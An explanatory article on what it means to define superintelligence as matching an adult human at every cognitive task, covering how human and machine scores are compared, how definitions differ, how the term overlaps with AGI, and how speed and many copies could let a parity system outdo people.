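# Superintelligence defined as matching an adult human at every cognitive task

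## What does it mean for a machine to match or exceed a human at a task?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) whose abilities reach or pass those of human beings across the whole range of thinking. Writers disagree about how far past human ability a system must go to earn the name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks for an intellect far above people in almost every field, while other definitions ask only that a system perform every cognitive task as well as an adult human can. Either way, somebody has to set a machine's result on a piece of work beside a person's result on the same work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, raise the two questions that any such comparison has to answer: on what tasks, and compared with which humans? (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses humans across most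 or all cognitive tasks; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

### Tasks, domains and scores

A task is a piece of work with a starting point, an end and some way to tell a good result from a bad one. "Multiply these two numbers" is a task, unlike "be clever". Success at a cognitive task depends on thinking, learning, remembering or communicating, not on physical strength or dexterity. A domain is a class of related tasks, such as chess, translation or medical diagnosis. Chess includes winning a full game, finding a forced mate in a given position and judging which player has the better position after twenty moves.

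Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, formalizes this arrangement. His test battery has a finite set of tasks divided into families (the domains), and each task has a scoring rule that turns the record of an attempt into a number between 0 and 1. Each family must hold at least five tasks, so that one lucky result cannot stand for a whole domain. The machine's score on a task is an average over repeated runs, which matters because the same AI system can produce very different results on the same task from run to run.

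The human score needs as much care as the machine's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the machine under the same conditions, including the same instructions, answer format and tools. For example, if a machine may search the internet during a history quiz and the people may not, the quiz compares searching with remembering. The choice of reference human (a typical adult, an expert or a champion) can also change the verdict on its own.

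A performance profile lists a system's scores across tasks beside a human's scores on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with hypothetical systems, and the scores below, which run from 0 to 100, are also invented.

| Task | What the score counts | Human | Machine | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Correct answers to 100 sums in ten minutes | 62 | 100 | +38 |
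| Chess | Points from 100 games against a fixed opponent | 20 | 98 | +78 |
| Reading a contract | Correct answers to 100 questions about its terms | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Planning a trip | Requirements met out of 100 (dates, budget, connections) | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Learning a new game | Points from 100 games after one hour of practice | 55 | 40 | −15 |

The chess score measures skill a player already has, however long it took to acquire, while the score in the last row measures how much skill a player gains at a new game from a fixed amount of practice. A machine that is unbeatable at chess can still be slow to learn a new game. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. On that view, a fair comparison between people and machines must start from the same scope of tasks and the same prior knowledge.

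### The margin, and what it cannot measure

Write a(t) for the machine's score on a task t and h(t) for the human's. The margin on that task is

m(t) = a(t) − h(t).

A machine exceeds the human where m(t) is positive, matches the human where it is zero, and falls short where it is negative. In the table, the machine matches or exceeds the human on four of five tasks. Its average margin is +21, but it is worse than the human at learning a new game.

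That average deserves little trust in any case, because scores on different tasks share no natural unit. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that there is almost never a reason why 0.75 on one task should equal 0.75 on another. Marking arithmetic and chess out of 5 instead of 100 lowers the average margin in the table from +21 to about −1, although it changes nothing about how anyone calculates or plays. The sign of each margin stays the same. Whether a machine matches a human at a task is therefore a more robust finding than the size of its lead, and much more robust than any total over several tasks.

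Researchers have tried to build a common unit for comparing performance across tasks. Burnell and colleagues convert each score into the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. These percentages are comparable across tasks, at least in form, but they stop at 100, so a system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample gets the same figure as one that beats them all by a wide margin.

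Work on video games supplies a unit without that limit. For years researchers tested learning programs on 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, and each game has its own way of counting points. They put the results on one scale with a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) ÷ (human's score − random player's score).

On this measure, random play scores 0% and the human benchmark scores 100%. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that MuZero, a game-playing program, reached 27,469% on the shooting game *Beam Rider*. On *Skiing*, flawless play would reach only about 108%, because the random score is −17,098.1, the human benchmark is −4,336.9 and the best attainable score is −3,272. The gap between these percentages reflects how much room each game leaves above the human benchmark at least as much as it reflects skill. The benchmark is also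 open to doubt, since the human scores may understate what people can do at these games.

Adults can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly with a little practice, and perfect play on both sides ends in a draw, so no machine can beat a practised human at it. A definition that required a machine to beat humans at every task would therefore be impossible to satisfy.

### A scale for performance within one domain

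Using grades instead of numbers is less precise but avoids some of these problems. *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky's entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital (last updated in June 2016), sorts a machine's performance within a domain into five grades. Most of the examples here come from a companion entry, *relative ability*.

- Optimal: nobody could do better. Computer play at checkers had reached this grade by 2007.
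- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin. In a contest of speed at arithmetic, a computer can be billions of times better than a person.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time. Chess programs of the late 1990s fit the description, since they played like exceptionally strong humans just before 1996 and always won by 2006.
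- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others. A chess program on a home computer in 1991 would win some games and lose some against a strong amateur.
- Subhuman: worse than most humans. MuZero was subhuman at the Atari game *Venture*, where it did no better than random play.

The par-human example shows how much the grade depends on the opponent. A strong amateur plays better chess than most people, so the same 1991 program would rank higher against the general public. The scale also does not fully avoid the problem of units, because the strong grade is separated from the weak one by "a significant margin", for which the entry gives no figure.

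The grades are not strictly ranked either, since one performance can earn two of them. Optimal play at tic-tac-toe is also par-human, because people can play it optimally too. Yudkowsky's own definition of superintelligence allows for such cases by requiring a system to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in each cognitive domain, so a draw at tic-tac-toe is good enough.

A single grade can also hide weak spots inside a domain. A program may play a complex game far better than any master and still occasionally make a move that a master can see is wrong. The companion entry has an additional grade for this, "efficient", which a program reaches when human advice no longer improves its results. Computer chess reached it only around 2016, so human advice could still improve the programs' play for ten years after they had begun to win every game. The entry also advises against the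 phrase "human-equivalent", which suggests a machine about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic. Such a balance seems unlikely in practice, because machines tend to be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The literature often calls this uneven capability "jagged".

### Breadth and height

The term "superintelligence" combines breadth and height, which can be measured separately using the margin, m(t). Breadth is how many tasks a system covers. In a comparison with humans, this is the share of tasks where m(t) is zero or more. Height is how large m(t) is on each task. The machine in the table has a breadth of four fifths, and on those tasks its height ranges from zero at planning a trip to 78 points at chess.

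The Atari results show that a program can have a higher average score than another yet beat the human benchmark on fewer games. MuZero had an average human-normalised score of 5,662% and beat the benchmark on 51 of the 57 games. Agent57, built by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, had a lower average, 4,766%, but beat the benchmark on all 57. The researchers also computed an average that capped each game's score at 100%, so that a huge lead at *Beam Rider* could not make up for a failure at *Venture*. On that capped average, Agent57 scored 100% and MuZero about 90%, the lowest of the six programs compared.

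The number of tasks a system covers depends on how one sorts the tasks into domains. Chojecki measures generality as the share of task families in which a system's mean score meets a set threshold, so a family can pass even if the system fails one of its tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example in which it is unclear which of two agents is more general. Both agents attempt six tasks of four pass-or-fail items each, and both average 0.625. Agent 1 passes at least one item in every task, while agent 2 fails two tasks completely, so agent 1 looks broader. But if the same 24 items are sorted into four subject domains, agent 1 fails every item in one domain. If they are sorted by difficulty, agent 2 is reliable on easy items and much worse on harder ones, while agent 1 is inconsistent at every level.

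Their remedy is to define generality as solving all tasks up to a given difficulty. They plot the share of items an agent solves at each level of difficulty, take the area under the curve as its capability, and count the agent as more general the closer the curve is to a single steep drop. On a test of 25 letter-series puzzles, one human subject scored as more general but less capable than one of the programs. The method needs a defensible measure of difficulty, which is not always available, and what is hard for people may be easy for machines. Still, it gives a precise meaning to the idea of a system that is very general but not very capable, such as a household assistant that can do any simple cognitive task but no difficult ones.

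Researchers who grade AI systems also differ on whether breadth comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, compares two schemes. Morris and colleagues grade systems by the minimum performance they reach across tasks and classify breadth as either "narrow" or "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-way split and propose five levels of breadth, based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent has mastered. An agent at the highest level can carry out the entire suite of human cognitive tasks in all domains, but need not perform them any better than mastery requires.

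Breadth and height of ability can also be combined in a single measure. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score as a reference point. This theoretical measure averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. A system can raise its average by covering new tasks or by improving at tasks it already covers, and the score does not distinguish between the two. The measure suits their purpose because they discuss intelligence as a continuum without fixing exact thresholds. They use the word superintelligence to mean superhuman ability across virtually all tasks, which excludes systems that are superhuman in a single domain. But they grant that a system that only matches human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

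Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how well a system must perform compared with humans, and they fall into two families. Under a parity definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs every cognitive task at least as well as an adult human. A superiority definition requires the system to exceed humans by a wide margin in all or nearly all domains.

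## What does it mean to define superintelligence as matching an adult human?

A parity definition calls a system superintelligent if it can perform any cognitive task that an adult human can. To state this formally, let T be the set of all cognitive tasks that an adult human can perform, and let m(t) again be the machine's score on a task minus the human's. The system is superintelligent if

m(t) ≥ 0 for every task t in T.

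In other words, the system's smallest margin over the human on any task in T must be zero or more. The machine in the earlier table fails because it is worse than the human at learning a new game. Its large leads at chess and arithmetic don't make up for this, since the definition doesn't average margins across tasks.

The formula uses only the sign of each margin, so it avoids the problem of units, and nobody has to decide how large a lead counts as superhuman. The drawback is that a system exactly equal to people at everything gets the same label as one that far exceeds them, because the definition sets a minimum for each skill but no maximum.

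In the formula, "perform" also has a precise meaning, "perform at least as well as the human does". The sentence leaves this vague, since a tourist with a phrasebook can perform the task of ordering dinner in Portuguese, though not well.

Tasks that no person can perform lie outside T, so a system can qualify without being able to do any of them. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "quality superintelligence" for a mind that can carry out intellectual tasks humans cannot manage in practice. Such a mind is not necessarily better or faster at the things humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects to definitions of AGI based on human abilities, partly because many tasks beyond human reach are still useful.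 The same objection applies to defining superintelligence as matching an adult human.

### "Any", "cognitive", "adult human" and "can"

"Any" here means "every", whereas Bostrom's definition refers only to "virtually all" domains of interest. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates his usage with a hypothetical system that exceeds human performance in all but three of 20 domains and still counts as superintelligent. That system would fail the parity definition if it were worse than the human in even one of the remaining three. A system exactly equal to the human in all 20 would pass the parity definition but fail Bostrom's. The parity definition therefore covers more domains but requires a lower level of performance, so neither definition implies the other.

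The word "every" also makes failure much easier to show than success. One task at which the machine does worse than the human is enough to show failure, but no finite list of successes can prove that the machine would match the human at all other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues raise a version of this problem against performance-based definitions of AGI, arguing that an evaluator would have to test the system on an ever-growing and poorly defined set of benchmarks.

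The word "cognitive" excludes bodily tasks from the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a test for human-level AI, also leaves out motor skills and touch, because it aims to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition that ignores physical tasks such as walking cannot be called general. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people find easiest, such as moving around, are hard for computers, while chess, which people find hard, turned out to be much easier for computers. Limiting the definition to cognitive tasks therefore leaves out some of the tasks that have been hardest for machines.

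Many everyday tasks are partly cognitive and partly physical. In the Coffee Test, which Goldfeder and colleagues attribute to the engineer Steve Wozniak, a machine must go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Finding the filters and working out how to use the coffee maker are cognitive tasks, but the machine must also physically pour the water. A parity definition needs a rule for either splitting such tasks into parts or classifying each one as cognitive or physical.

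"Adult human" could mean a typical adult or any adult at all. A typical adult would score close to zero at reading a chest X-ray, drafting a will, or interpreting between Korean and English, so a machine could match that adult with very little skill. If the phrase means any adult, the machine has to match a radiologist, a lawyer and a professional interpreter at their respective tasks. In the notation above, h(t) is either a typical adult's score on task t or the highest score any adult achieves on it. The choice also affects which tasks belong to T, because "an adult human" can perform a task limited to a few specialists only if the phrase means any adult.

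No individual meets that more demanding standard. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, points out that no single human brain matches every other human brain on all tasks, although the human population as a whole does. *A Definition of AGI* uses abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and deliberately does not combine everything that all such individuals know and can do.

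"Can" might refer to what someone is able to do now or to what they could do after training. An adult who speaks no Finnish cannot translate a Finnish novel today, but might be able to after years of study. Whether the translation belongs in T depends on how much study the definition allows. The same question applies to the machine, which may already have the skill or may need time to learn it. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI partly by whether the system must do tasks straight away or be able to learn them. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, likewise distinguish being trainable for any task from being able to perform many tasks specified in advance.

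These two readings are similar if T includes long tasks, because learning is itself a cognitive task. For example, if T includes "study Finnish for three years, then translate this novel", a machine that matches the adult at every task in T must also match what the adult could learn in that time. But if T includes only tasks that take an hour or a day, a machine could pass without being able to learn a profession.

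Genewein and colleagues also note that better technology and education make people more capable, so any threshold based on human performance moves. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the work. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the threshold for AGI at roughly the median performance of people today.

### Who uses this definition?

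The parity definition has no clear author or date. No prominent research source seems to define superintelligence in exactly these words, although recent US bills come close with the phrase "match or exceed". *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists seven definitions of superintelligence, all of which require a machine that is better than humans or more capable than AGI. One describes an AI that can "outwit" humans in every or almost every intellectual sphere. The review also quotes a nearly identical definition of human-level AI, except that the machine only has to match humans.

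The closest definition in the review's list is for another term, "superhuman general-purpose AI", which refers to systems that are as good as or better than humans across nearly all tasks. A system could meet this definition by only matching humans at nearly all tasks, yet the review groups the term with superintelligence, under AI that goes beyond human performance.

AI Impacts uses "superhuman" in a similar way, on a page it marks as incomplete, for a set of AI systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and do substantially better than humans on some. This is more lenient than the parity definition because it allows a few exceptions and lets several systems share the work, so that one could translate while another played chess. But it is stricter in requiring a substantial lead on some tasks, so a system exactly equal to humans at everything would meet the parity definition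 but not this one.

AI Impacts has a good reason not to require machines to outperform people at every task. People already get much of the possible value from tasks such as choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking or writing down a phone number. A machine might do these things faster or more cheaply, but it could hardly do them much better.

Genewein and colleagues come closest to using "superintelligence" to mean parity with humans. They remark that a system matching human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably qualify, and they place such a system between their own definitions of AGI and ASI. Their AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while their ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The standard in their remark is higher than the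 parity definition in requiring expert rather than typical adult performance, but lower in requiring it on a broad set of tasks rather than every task. The researchers say that their purposes do not require finer distinctions, and they continue to use "ASI" for the higher level.

Bostrom (2026) does not define AGI or superintelligence precisely either. He declines to do so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on how soon people should want superintelligence to arrive, because his argument does not depend on where the line between them falls. He weighs the risk that AI kills everyone against the years of life that better medicine might add. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if nothing goes wrong. Launching it then raises life expectancy if the risk x satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is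 true for any risk below about 97%. Given an assumption about how the technology would affect human health, the result is the same whether the technology matches human abilities or far exceeds them. Bostrom first presents the model as a choice about launching superintelligence, then gives a more general version about launching AGI.

His 2014 book comes closer to the parity wording. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* claims that the book uses three different conceptions of intelligence, one of which is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can. On this reading, though, the phrase describes intelligence in general, and Bostrom still reserves "superintelligence" for something far above it. The book also describes a "speed superintelligence", which, according to *Superintelligence 5*, could do what a human does, but faster. If scores measure only the quality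 of the finished work, such a mind might have a margin of zero on every task, and it would score higher than a human only if the scores also took time into account.

### The overlap with AGI

Discussions of AGI often use wording close to the parity definition of superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues. This differs from the parity definition only in including "pretty much" and omitting "adult". In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Hassabis said that AGI would be able to exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and that he and his colleagues had consistently held this view. The Institute for Law & AI's review includes several other definitions of AGI that refer to all the tasks a human can perform, and weaker ones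 that refer to "a wide range" of tasks.

Hassabis can use "AGI" to mean something more demanding than parity with a typical adult. In a later interview with Big Technology, he stressed that he meant *all* human cognitive capabilities, including those of the most admired scientists and artists. The system would have to come up with a groundbreaking mathematical conjecture as well as solve one, and very few adults can do that. If the parity definition refers to a typical adult, a system could therefore count as superintelligent and still fall short of AGI as Hassabis describes it, even though superintelligence is usually the more demanding term.

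*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI and superintelligence, distinguishes three levels of AI. "Weak" AGI is a general-purpose system at about the level of an average human. "Full" AGI can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. Superintelligence ranks above both, far surpassing humans in all domains and outperforming their collective expertise. The terms still overlap, because the essay also calls full AGI "super-human" general-purpose AI.

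Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London who has designed a test for superintelligence, told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that some people consider AGI a form of superintelligence and that no clear boundary separates the two. His own definition is much stricter than matching a human. It requires a system to be superhuman and flawless at finding the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable, which rules out humans by definition.

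The table shows how different names have become attached to similar levels of performance.

| Source | Level of performance | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Median human level on most cognitive tasks | AGI |
| Hassabis, in Kantrowitz | All the cognitive capabilities humans can exhibit | AGI |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Expert level or better on roughly all intellectual tasks | Full AGI, or "super-human" general-purpose AI |
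| Institute for Law & AI | As good as or better than humans on nearly all tasks | Superhuman general-purpose AI |
| AI Impacts | Human level on virtually all tasks, substantially better on some | Superhuman AI |
| Genewein and colleagues | Expert level, but not above, on a broad set of tasks | Arguably a form of superintelligence |
| Parity definition | At least the level of an adult human on every cognitive task | Superintelligence |

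### Is it only a new label for AGI?

If the parity definition sets almost the same threshold as AGI, it seems to do little more than give AGI a grander name. It also leaves no separate word for systems far above human level. The scale in Yudkowsky's Arbital entry places a machine that is par-human at every task far below one that is strongly superhuman at every task, but the parity definition calls both superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues' whole report is about how AI might develop from AGI to ASI, and they would need a new name for their subject if the two terms meant the same thing.

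The loss also matters in public debate. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and wrongly assume they mean the same thing by it. Their warning is mainly about AGI, but they include superintelligence among the terms people use with conflicting goals in mind. A company that announced superintelligence under the parity definition might be reporting what a competitor would call AGI, while the public imagined a machine far beyond any human. Hassabis has a related worry about AGI. When Big Technology asked him about OpenAI head Sam Altman's suggestion that the field has already rushed past AGI and is moving towards superintelligence, he firmly disagreed and said AGI should not become a marketing term.

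Defenders of the parity definition can reply that the distinction would make little difference in practice, because a system that was no worse than humans at anything would already be superhuman overall. *Keep the Future Human* supports part of this reply, although it treats AGI and superintelligence as separate terms. Its chapter on terminology, *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, says that no human has the intelligence of a full AGI, which would match that of a large group of top experts combined. Elsewhere, the essay asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of merged into one tireless person who speaks 100 languages and works for less than the minimum wage.

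The standard this definition sets depends on which adult human is meant. If the machine must match whichever adult is best at each task, it must equal the best radiologist at reading X-rays, the best lawyer at drafting wills and the best interpreter at interpreting Korean. No single person can do all of that, so such a machine would have a wider range of skills than any individual, even if it never beat the leading specialist in any field.

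That reasoning is much weaker if the bar is a typical adult. Suppose a machine reached the median adult score on every task and never exceeded it. Few people could do the same. If scores on ten tasks were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would reach the median on all ten, although the true share would be higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. But the machine would have no speciality. It could not read an X-ray as well as a radiologist or do the work of a team of experts.

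Calling that machine superhuman assumes that AI abilities develop so unevenly that systems will be far above human level at many tasks by the time they reach it at their weakest. Genewein and colleagues expect something like this. They think the first AGI will outdo people at many tasks because today's models already do so but lack breadth. The forecast is reasonable, but it does not follow from the definition, which a system that only equalled people at every task would also satisfy. Researchers will be able to test the forecast when a system first matches people at every task, by measuring how far it exceeds them at each one.

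A large lead on many tasks would still not make the system superintelligent in the stricter sense. It might be thousands of times faster than any person at arithmetic but only as good as an adult at planning or judging character. Bostrom's definition requires a great lead in virtually all domains, and Genewein and colleagues' definition requires a system to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. If the reply's forecast is right, a parity system would be more capable overall than a human being, but that would not by itself satisfy either definition.

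## How can a machine that need only match an adult be far better than any human?

The parity definition sets a minimum for each skill but no maximum, so two machines that meet it can differ greatly in ability. The ten tasks below illustrate this with invented scores. The top three rows count amounts of work, so that "a thousand times better" has a plain meaning.

| Task | Adult | Machine A | Machine B |
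|---|---|---|---|
| Sums done correctly in an hour | 200 | 200,000 | 200 |
| Digits recalled exactly after one hearing | 7 | 7,000 | 7 |
| Pages searched for a name in an hour | 90 | 90,000 | 90 |
| Questions about a contract, out of 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Requirements met in planning a trip, out of 100 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Points at a new board game after an hour's practice | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Faults found in an argument, out of 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
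| Marks for a letter of condolence, out of 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Marks for explaining fractions to a child, out of 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Marks for settling a quarrel by telephone, out of 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Of ten tasks, Machine A equals the adult on seven and is a thousand times better on the other three, while Machine B equals the adult on all ten. Each machine's smallest margin over the adult is zero, so both are superintelligent under the definition. Raising Machine A's arithmetic to a million times the adult's would not change its classification.

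The reasons to expect a machine like A rather than B come from facts about computers and people, not from the definition.

### The last skill to reach human level

AI Impacts (2014) forecast, much as Genewein and colleagues did, that the first machine at least as good as people at every mental skill would be much better than people at many of them. The main reason is that a machine meets the parity definition only when its slowest skill reaches the adult's level, and by then its other skills have had extra time to improve. Some problems turn out to be easy for AI and others hard, as *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* points out, so the machine's skills will be at different levels if each keeps improving at its own rate.

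Suppose a machine has ten skills that each double every year and reach the adult's level one at a time, a year apart. The machine meets the definition when the tenth skill reaches that level. By then the ninth is at twice the adult's level, and the first has doubled nine times, to 2⁹ = 512 times that level. The 512 is only illustrative, because real skills do not double on a schedule and some tasks leave no room above the human level. But if skills mature at different times and keep improving after they match people, the earlier ones will already be past the human level when the last one reaches it.

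AI Impacts also considered a looser notion, a machine "competitive with a human" that has some superhuman talents but lacks some human skills. This is hard to define usefully, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that standard a microscope might be superhuman. AI Impacts therefore kept the requirement that the machine be at least as good as a human at every skill, but warned that the effects people predict from such a machine might come before any machine qualifies. In the example, a system with nine of its ten skills at or above the adult's level would already be 256 times better than a person at one of those nine.

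### Arithmetic, recall and borrowed programs

Computers are far ahead of people at arithmetic, exact recall and some games, and a general system does not have to relearn any of this. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) imagines a company that invites the public to test its new human-level AI. When a visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize a phone number, it fails at both, and the company explains that most people cannot do these things either. The scene is absurd because any ordinary computer can do both, so the company would have to withhold abilities that take almost no effort to add.

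A language model cannot directly use its chip's ability to do arithmetic, just as a person cannot count the firings of their own neurons. It has to call a separate program. Genewein and colleagues describe how a system would break a problem into parts and send those that need superhuman precision to a code interpreter or a simulator. People can use calculators too, and an adult with one would close much of the gap in the table's first row. The remaining gap is in speed, because a program can pass thousands of sums to another program in the time a person needs to type one.

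An advantage in arithmetic would make a system much better overall only if it spread to other kinds of thinking. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (first drafted in 2016), Kaj Sotala gives a reason to think it might. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people imagining how a situation will unfold tend to handle about three causes and six steps, possibly because of limits on working memory. Computer models can include thousands or tens of thousands of variables. A system whose own planning could handle that many variables would have an advantage in economics or logistics as well as arithmetic.

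Sotala cautions that human working memory differs from computer memory, so adding memory chips to a simulated brain would not enlarge its working memory. People's working memories may differ because some people are better at separating relevant information from irrelevant, which depends on how the brain is organized. To outdo humans at planning, a machine would therefore need better software as well as more hardware.

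### One system with everybody's skills

A machine that has to match the best adult at each task will have a wider range of skills than any individual. For example, if a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer each score 90 in their own field and 10 in the other two, each averages about 37 across the three. A machine that scores 90 in all three averages 90, even though it only matches the specialist in each field.

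Yampolskiy observes that one person can learn only a small share of all domains, and that nobody can transfer skills from one head to another to collect them all. Software can, at least in theory, have every skill, and it can choose among many methods for each problem. *Keep the Future Human* adds that developers can transfer whole sets of skills between separate neural networks by merging what they have learned.

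Whether anyone could build such a machine at a reasonable price is a separate matter. AI Impacts notes that if each brain had room for only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine able to do any career would have to store far more than a brain does, and might cost more to run than a human worker. The human population is a system with all these skills, and each task it performs takes only one person's labour. So such a system is physically possible, but the skills may not fit into anything as compact as one brain.

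Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent combining the abilities of 2020's machines would on average have outperformed any person, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. But his average covers all possible problems, including huge numbers that no person has any reason to solve. An agent could have a very high average and still fail the parity definition because it was worse than an adult at one task, such as explaining fractions to a child.

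### Speed, numbers and quality

A machine might also outdo people by being faster, by running in many copies, or by thinking in ways that people cannot. Bostrom's 2014 book calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and the reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 5*, describes each one.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the usual comparison between brains and electronics. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor's clock can tick two billion times, which is about ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres per second, while light travels at 300 million. But these ratios compare components, and one clock tick does much less than a thought. A computer that needed ten million ticks to do the work of one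 neuron firing would gain no speed from its faster clock.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves as people add members or organize them better. It does best at jobs that divide into parts. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Collective superintelligence* reserves the term for groups whose performance across many general domains "vastly outstrips" that of any current cognitive system, so a crowd of average minds would not qualify just by being large.

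Software has an advantage over people because a program can be copied in minutes or hours, while training another doctor takes years. An essay on the website Edge points out that each copy of an artificial mind could start with all the knowledge its predecessors had gathered. Copies could also share what they learn afterwards. Genewein and colleagues add that an operator could start copies when there was work and halt them without losing anything when there was none.

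A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice, much as human language and mathematics are beyond other animals. Yampolskiy mentions a modest example from a narrow system, which estimates a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina. In principle, this difference in quality is only a difference in speed, because a person with enough paper could carry out the same computation by hand. But at one step per second, without sleep, the person would need about 63 years to complete the two billion steps that a processor takes in one second.

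According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom thinks that each of the three forms could eventually produce the others, for instance if a fast mind used its extra time to design a better one. Yampolskiy concludes from the same list that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because an AGI could achieve all three. But by AGI he means a system that can learn anything that any agent can learn, and a system that only matches an adult might not be able to do that.

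### What 10,000 fast copies could do

The following calculation is an illustration, and its inputs are not forecasts. Suppose a company has one system that matches an adult at every cognitive task. It runs 10,000 copies, each 50 times faster than a person, so that each copy does in one year what an adult would need 50 years to do. Then

10,000 × 50 = 500,000 person-years of work per year.

Each copy's work is no better than an adult's, but together the copies produce as much as half a million adults. Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence.

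The figure of 500,000 assumes that the work divides perfectly among the copies, but most large projects do not divide that way. Some steps have to wait for the result of an earlier step, and extra copies do not make these steps shorter. Physical experiments also take time, however fast the researchers think. A drug trial, for example, has to wait for the patients' bodies to respond. Genewein and colleagues list the time needed for physical experiments and for manufacturing as basic limits on any superintelligence.

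Let P be the work that copies can share, S the work that must proceed in sequence, both in person-years, and E the years of waiting for experiments. With N copies at k times human speed, and no overlap between the stages, the project takes

T = P ÷ (N × k) + S ÷ k + E years.

Take a research project with P = 500,000, S = 100 and E = 3.

| Researchers | Shared work | Steps in sequence | Experiments | Total |
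|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | 50 years | 100 years | 3 years | 153 years |
| 10,000 copies, 50 times human speed | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| 100,000 copies, 50 times human speed | 0.1 years | 2 years | 3 years | 5.1 years |
| 10,000 copies, 500 times human speed | 0.1 years | 0.2 years | 3 years | 3.3 years |

The copies take six years to finish what the simple calculation puts at about one year of work, so their real output is roughly 83,000 person-years per year, a sixth of the original estimate. They are still about 25 times faster than a human team of the same size. Making the copies ten times faster would save almost three years, compared with less than one year for having ten times as many. The reading group gives a smaller example. A person working ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel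 find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

The formula also leaves out the effort of coordination and the chance that identical copies will make identical mistakes. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical systems would gain from working together. The history of science also gives some reason to doubt that more researchers bring proportionally more discoveries. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by a similar factor. He blamed poor organization, and others replied that earlier scientists had solved the easier problems. Either explanation would support the doubt, but his count was unpublished, so it is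 weak evidence.

The number of copies anyone could run depends on what each one costs. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for $10 billion a year should count as human-level. At that price, 10,000 copies would cost $100 trillion a year, so nobody would run them. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that, on recent trends, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. After ten years at that rate, each copy would cost less than $10,000 a year. They also warn that more advanced systems may need much more computing power, which would offset some of the saving.

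### A simulated brain at human speed

Still, parity does not logically imply superiority. Suppose engineers simulate one adult's brain in full detail, connect it to a screen and keyboard, and run a single copy at the original's speed. If that adult is the reference human, the simulation meets the parity definition without outperforming them at any task.

The example depends on which adult the system must match. If it must match the best adult at each task, one simulated brain is not enough. The engineers would need a library of simulated specialists and a way to send each task to the right one. Even then, the library would not surpass the best person at any single task.

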